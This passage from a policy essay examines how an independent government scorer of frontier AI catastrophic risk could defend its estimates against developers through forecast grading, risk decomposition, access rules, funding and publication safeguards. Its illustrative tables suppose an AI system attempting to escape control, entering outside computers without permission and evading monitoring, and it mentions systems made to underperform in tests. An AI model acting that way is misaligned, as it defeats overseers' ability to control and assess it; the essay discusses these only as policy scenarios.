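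*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes having software do much of the scoring. A government agency or outside body would build several forecasting systems with read-only access to every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each system would separately forecast the chance of specific disasters one, three, six and twelve months ahead, and regulators would act on the forecasts. Unlike human scorers, software has no career interests or history of political donations. However, Abaluck would build the systems on frontier models, so their main component would come from the developers being assessed.

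Other proposals try to stop developers from choosing their own assessors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) suggests a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers, so auditors would not have to please one developer to get hired by the next. But developers would pay through an opt-in fee, and could presumably opt out again. *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group ARI, would have government officials carry out the main examination. Developers could choose some accredited verifiers, but the government would eventually assign one for each type of risk.

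A Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would give the work to the Energy Department. PYMNTS reports that the department would collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control, and that developers could not deploy a system until it met the programme's criteria. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* adds that violators would face steep daily fines. These powers are strong against developers, but they would not protect the programme from a president, who could redirect it much as the Commerce Secretary redirected the US AI Safety Institute in 2025.

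Congress could also hire its own experts, as it did for budgets when it created the CBO. In October 2026 five House members introduced a bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology, according to Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). One was Jay Obernolte, the Republican behind the FRONTIER Act. The office would revive the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress closed in 1995. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) supports the idea because lobbyists for AI companies are already offering draft bills to members who lack the expertise to judge them. OTA's board was split evenly between the parties, but the closure showed that having a say in the office didn't make them need it.

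NSCEB, a commission that Congress set up to study biotechnology, has made a more modest proposal. Its *Tech FUTURES Act fact sheet* (2026) describes a bill to write the science and technology team at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) into law. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Needs Foresight on Future AI Risks* had earlier proposed that this team assess catastrophic risks from AI, drawing on the work of professional forecasters. The team would share the GAO's legal protections, but also the current fight over who runs the agency.

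### Disputing the record

Suppose Congress creates a scorer and requires developers to publish their own risk estimates. Many would have to change their practices, since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that even the leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds. Suppose also that one developer reports a 0.1% chance that its system will cause a catastrophe in any given year, while the scorer estimates 1% for the same system. If the law requires expensive extra safeguards above 0.5%, the developer has a good reason to fight the scorer's estimate.

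After ten quiet years, critics of an AI risk scorer could point out that it predicted a catastrophe that never came. The CBO answers such charges by publishing its past errors, and critics keep asking for more. A House bill described in the National Taxpayers Union's *New Legislation Seeks Greater Accountability for CBO’s Estimates* would make the office publish follow-up studies of major laws. But the CBO can compare most of its forecasts with actual outcomes, while the AI scorer would have only ten years without a catastrophe to check its forecast against.

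If the risk stays constant, the chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is:

- on the developer's figure, 0.999¹⁰ = 99.0%
- on the scorer's figure, 0.99¹⁰ = 90.4%

Dividing one by the other gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, meaning that ten quiet years are only 1.1 times as probable if the developer is right as if the scorer is right. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely to be right should now give the developer a 52% chance.

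If the scorer puts the annual risk of catastrophe at 1% and the developer puts it at 0.1%, each quiet year multiplies the likelihood ratio in favour of the developer's estimate by 0.999 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.009. It would take about 250 quiet years to reach a ratio of 10, which would be fairly strong evidence. Pooling five developers with similar systems and similar disputes would shorten the wait to about 50 years, but developers replace their systems within months, and an old system's clean record is weak evidence about its successor. A catastrophe in the first year would favour the scorer's estimate by ten to one, but the dispute needs to be settled before one happens.

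### Forecasts that events can check

The scorer can build a track record on smaller events. The scorer and the developer would both register forecasts of incidents and test results over the next few months, and an outsider would grade them. A common grade is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster gets 0, the worst possible score is 1, and anyone who says 50% every time gets 0.25.

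Here is an invented example with four forecasts:

| Event in the next three months | Developer's forecast | Scorer's forecast | Did it happen? | Developer's squared error | Scorer's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers defeat the system's safeguards | 20% | 60% | Yes | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| The system enters an outside computer without permission | 10% | 40% | Yes | 0.81 | 0.36 |
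| The next version reaches the developer's early-warning threshold | 30% | 50% | No | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Monitoring misses more than 30% of planted sabotage | 10% | 30% | No | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Brier score | | | | 0.39 | 0.22 |

The developer did worse than someone who answered 50% every time. The result of four forecasts could easily be luck, but a few hundred would either make it much harder to call the scorer alarmist or show that it is alarmist.

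Grading the catastrophe estimates themselves in this way would be misleading. In a year without a catastrophe, the developer's estimate of 0.1% has a squared error of 0.000001 and the scorer's estimate of 1% has a squared error of 0.0001, so the developer scores better. That would happen in 99 years out of 100 even if the scorer's estimate were exactly right.

The two sides therefore need some way to get from events they can check to the one they can't. Risk modelling for frontier AI is still "nascent" compared with other safety-critical industries, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which describes one method that would help. Analysts split a disaster into a sequence of steps, estimate each one and combine the results. The dispute might then look like this:

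| Step | Developer | Scorer |
|---|---|---|
| The system makes a serious attempt to escape control during the year | 20% | 40% |
| The developer's monitoring misses the attempt | 5% | 25% |
| The missed attempt becomes a catastrophe | 10% | 10% |
| All three happen | 0.1% | 1% |

Tests can improve the estimates for the first two steps. If testers plant fake escape attempts and the monitoring misses a quarter of them, the developer's total rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, even if its other estimates were right.

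Nobody can test the last step, so the 10% that both sides assign to it may be badly wrong. If the true figure is 1%, the scorer's own calculation gives a total of 0.1%, the number it was disputing. The scorer could have won every round of the forecasting contest and still have overstated the chance of a catastrophe by a factor of ten, or just as easily have understated it.

Success might also fail to carry over for three other reasons. A catastrophe might come by a route that neither side listed, and *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that analysts have not anticipated many of the possible harms. A developer might make its system underperform in tests, though the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this. And a forecaster who is good with probabilities around 40% may be very bad at telling 1% from 0.1%. The scorer could test that skill, though not its judgement about catastrophes,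 on rare events that people would survive. If it gives 500 unrelated events a 1% chance each, about five should happen, while a developer who gives them 0.1% would expect one at most.

### Alleging bias

Next the developer points out that many of the scorer's staff used to work for groups that campaign about the dangers of AI. This may well be true, because people who worry about a risk are more likely to study it. The CBO's best answer to this charge in 2017 and 2025 was that Republicans had chosen the director who signed the scores. Similarly, the AI scorer would need a head, or one of several, known for thinking that AI's critics exaggerate. The developer would find it much harder to dismiss an estimate of 1% signed by that person. Staff would also have to sell any shares in developers, and wait a year or two before taking a job with one.

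Written rules would help too. In *Make the OBR boring again*, published in City AM, Aikman argued that the OBR would keep attracting attacks until it worked within a framework of rules, using its judgement about productivity growth as the example. An AI scorer could commit in advance to a rule for how far one alarming test should move its estimate. As another safeguard, *Dark Speculation* suggests keeping the people who imagine disasters apart from those who assign the probabilities. Someone who has spent months on a frightening scenario may come to find it too plausible.

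The scorer would have to decide how much to reveal about its staff. *Scoring the Score Keepers*, a report from the transparency group OpenTheBooks, criticizes the CBO for not releasing employees' names, salaries or titles. Anonymity makes it harder for a developer to harass analysts or tempt them with jobs, but makes a charge of bias harder to refute. Publishing employment histories without names might be a reasonable compromise.

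All of this could fail if the scorer's risk estimates are always higher than the developers', because the scorer will look biased even if the developers are always too optimistic. The scorer should therefore use the same method for every company and say so when a developer has overstated a risk. Developers would quote those findings, just as the White House quoted the CBO on tariffs, and would then find it awkward to call the scorer corrupt.

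### Limiting access

The scorer's figure depends heavily on its claim that monitoring misses a quarter of escape attempts. The developer then stops supplying the monitoring logs, citing trade secrets.

The law that established Britain's OBR gives it a right to government information it reasonably needs. METR has no such right, and a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's proposals pointed out that a company could cooperate while the findings did it little harm and withdraw once an audit threatened to constrain it. Another reader replied that bank examiners have access by law. An AI scorer would need the same kind of law, with fines large enough to matter to a very rich company. The law should also let the scorer decide what to remove from its reports. Developers could ask for cuts and appeal to a judge, but they could not remove the estimate itself.

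A right to documents does not help if the developer never creates them, or if a dispute over them goes to court and outlasts the system, as Kevin Page's case in Canada outlasted his term. A better defence would be to give developers a reason to disclose, by having the law apply the upper end of the scorer's risk estimate until they supply the evidence. Suppose that, without the logs, the scorer can say only that monitoring misses between 5% and 50% of attempts, so its estimate of the yearly risk ranges from 0.2% to 2%. A developer whose logs would show a 1% risk would then be treated as posing a 2% risk for as long as it withheld them.

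Under that rule, a careless or hostile scorer could demand impossible amounts of data and then penalise the developer for not having it. Someone outside the office would have to check that its requests were reasonable.

### Lobbying against the budget

A developer that fails to discredit an estimate could ask friendly legislators to halve the scorer's funding. Fiscal scorekeepers usually guard against this with a multi-year budget like the OBR's. A fixed budget could soon be too small for an AI scorer, because testing gets more expensive as systems improve. The law would need to tie funding to the cost of the work, perhaps through a compulsory levy on developers that does not depend on their scores.

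The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that an expanded federal testing centre would cost $155-275 million to set up and $67-155 million a year to run. The CBO's budget is near the bottom of the range for running costs. According to Capitol Hill Citizen (2025), 34 House Democrats requested $6 million that year to restart OTA, which would pay for some useful reports but very little testing. It would also leave the office as dependent as METR on free use of the developers' systems.

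A later Congress can change any funding law. Abolishing the OBR would require an Act of Parliament, as the Institute for Government notes, but Congress got rid of OTA by not funding it. An office is better protected when both parties expect to use its numbers, as they do the CBO's. An office that published only warnings about AI would help just the side that wanted tighter rules, so legislators close to the industry would have no reason to save it.

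The scorer could withstand this pressure by scoring bills as well as AI systems, because both supporters and opponents of regulation would then have something to lose if the office closed. Suppose a senator proposes a licensing scheme and the scorer estimates that it would reduce the yearly risk only from 1% to 0.9%. Opponents of the scheme would quote that figure. If the scorer then estimated that the next bill would cut the risk in half at little cost, that bill's supporters would quote the score.

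There is also a legal argument for placing the scorer in Congress. The Federation of American Scientists warns in its clearinghouse proposal that recent Supreme Court decisions have newly constrained the independence of federal agencies. A congressional office would be further from the president, but the Court ruled in a 1986 case about the 1985 deficit limits that Congress could not give executive power to an official it could remove. A congressional scorer could therefore publish the 1%, but an executive agency or a court would have to act on it.

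### Commissioning a rival estimate

The developer then pays a consultancy to assess the system, and the consultancy arrives at 0.1%. Fiscal scorekeepers face rival estimators too. A think-tank rival to the CBO was launching in June 2025 as Republicans attacked the office's growth forecast, according to The Washington Stand's *Pressure Growing on Hill for CBO Reforms* (2025). The independent groups whose estimates supported the CBO's that summer could produce them because tax law and economic data are public. Outsiders could check an AI scorer only if some of them could see the developer's evidence, which is an argument for giving access to several bodies rather than one.

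The AI Futures Project's average of several assessors' estimates is a version of this, but the result depends on the averaging method. Suppose two assessors say 1% and two say 0.1%. The ordinary average is 0.55%, above the legal threshold of 0.5%. The geometric mean, which forecasters often prefer for small probabilities, is 0.32%, below the threshold. A developer could win the dispute by changing the formula, much as senators changed the baseline in 2025. The law would have to fix the formula in advance and prevent developers from choosing the assessors.

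Rival estimates can be useful if they follow common rules. *Safety Cases* (2024) recommends that regulators hear a "risk case" from third-party experts alongside the developer's argument that its system is safe. In such a hearing, the consultancy would have to fill in the same table of steps as the scorer, so everyone could see whether the two disagreed about monitoring or about something untestable. The developer should also have to register every estimate it commissions before the work starts, so that it can't commission several and publish only the lowest.

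Even a well-run hearing might leave the public thinking that experts disagree, which may be all the developer wants. The developer can also afford more experts than the scorer can.

### Making the estimate matter

A developer would have little need to attack an estimate that it could safely ignore. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reports that the White House accord of September 2026 sets no penalties and does not require signatories to publish audit results. OpenAI has suggested compulsory federal testing before release, but *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) found that under the company's plan the evaluator could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. Budget cuts that made the evaluator miss its deadline would therefore let the developer release without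 a completed evaluation.

The level of the limit matters as much as its existence. The AI Futures Project's example of 1% a month adds up to more than 11% a year. In the scenario, the developer's estimate of 0.1% a year and the scorer's of 1% both fall well below this limit, so the law would not affect their dispute. The group calls its threshold "enormously high", and chose it because it doubts that the United States could do much better without cooperation from China.

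A single limit also causes the problem Britain has with fiscal headroom. If duties begin at an estimated risk of 0.5%, the difference between 0.49% and 0.51% is worth a lot of money to the developer, even though it is scientifically meaningless. Duties that increase gradually with the estimate would give developers less reason to fight over each small revision.

Because the record can't settle the dispute, much depends on who has the burden of proof. Wasil, Clymer and Krueger (2024) argue in *Affirmative safety* that developers should have to show that their risks are below limits set by a regulator. Under that rule, an unresolved argument over whether the risk is 0.1% or 1% keeps the system off the market. If the government has to prove danger instead, as under the bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026, the same unresolved argument lets the developer release the system. The developer then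 only has to create doubt, which is much easier than showing that the risk is below a limit.

Merlo and Leung (2025), in *Is the Office for Budget Responsibility anti-democratic?*, raise the objection that the OBR's numbers can shift power from elected politicians to unelected experts. Giving an AI risk estimate so much force invites the same objection. One answer is to divide the work. Under a proposal in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, private organisations would test AI products and government bodies would decide how much risk is acceptable. Politicians would set the 0.5% limit, and the scorer would only estimate a system's risk against it. This answers part of the objection, but a disputed assumption in the estimate could still cost a company billions.

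### Publishing a number that moves shares

Several frontier developers are listed companies or belong to one. An estimate that lowers the share price of a $1 trillion developer by 1% costs its shareholders $10 billion, and anyone who sees the estimate early can profit. Outsiders hunted for the OBR's forecast and would have at least as much reason to hunt for an AI risk estimate.

The scorer would need to publish on dates fixed far in advance, while the stock market is closed, and give everyone the score at the same time. Fixed dates would stop a minister or a developer from delaying an awkward report. The scorer should put the file on the public server only at the moment of release, and pay outsiders to try to break into the server beforehand.

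The hardest question is what to show the developer. Its engineers can catch factual errors and point out dangerous technical details, but each extra reader makes a leak more likely. The scorer could send them the technical chapters to check and withhold the final estimate until publication. If the chapters made the estimate obvious, the readers would have to sign a list and accept a ban on trading, and the developer would lose the right to an early look if the estimate leaked.

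If the scorer found an urgent danger between fixed publication dates, it would need to warn the government immediately and publish soon afterwards, under a rule that covers both steps. Without such a rule, officials could keep the warning secret indefinitely, or a developer could accuse the scorer of timing publication to hurt the company's share price.

### Would anyone defend it?

All these protections depend on somebody powerful wanting an honest estimate. Governments may not want one, because they want the economic growth and military advantages of AI and fear falling behind China. Developers want to release their systems. Both would find a 0.1% estimate of catastrophic risk more convenient than a 1% estimate. A finance ministry that publishes overly optimistic forecasts may have to pay higher interest rates within days, but nobody has to pay more the next day because an estimate of catastrophic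 risk was too low.

Recent events in the United States make this objection hard to dismiss. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the federal AI testing centre, nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department, were informally answering to a White House office. The report does not show that anyone changed a finding, but a scorer inside the same department could expect similar treatment.

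Governments may sometimes want high risk estimates. The AI Futures Project worries that officials could use risk assessments to punish a company they disliked. A developer out of favour with the president might then want an independent scorer as protection from a political one.

Developers might also defend a scorer that restrained their rivals. Gan models three developers racing through the period in which AI overtakes human experts. Each gains by arriving first but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. In Gan's baseline they finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research, set to maximise the developers' own combined payoff, would extend the race to 69 months and cut the chance to about 6%. These figures are illustrative, not forecasts, but the reasoning is sound. A developer that would lose by obeying an estimate alone could gain if its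 rivals had to obey it too. More than 1,000 employees of frontier companies have asked the US government to help create ways of pacing AI development. Each company would still be tempted to support the scorer in general while fighting its own score.

Insurers are another possible ally, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. *Dark Speculation* proposes that underwriters assign the probabilities, partly for this reason. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes an encouraging precedent, in which more than 20 German entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. This was the beginning of the TÜV inspection system. But boilers exploded often enough for their owners to see the value of inspection. The worst AI catastrophes would also cause more damage than any insurer could pay for, and losses beyond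 the point of bankruptcy would give an insurer no further reason to avoid underestimating the risk.

The objection is therefore strongest for the largest risks. Smaller incidents have victims, such as hospitals, banks and foreign governments, who will want to know why nobody warned them. A scorer that had forecast those incidents well would have allies among the victims when it published an estimate of a larger risk, and also in an opposition party looking for evidence against the government.

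An independent scorer would need years to become secure. Kopits's test is whether a scorer has criticised governments of different parties over at least two elections, so an American scorer that opened in 2027 could not pass before the end of 2030. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's members gave median dates in the same period, between 2027 and 2030, for AI that fully automates coding.
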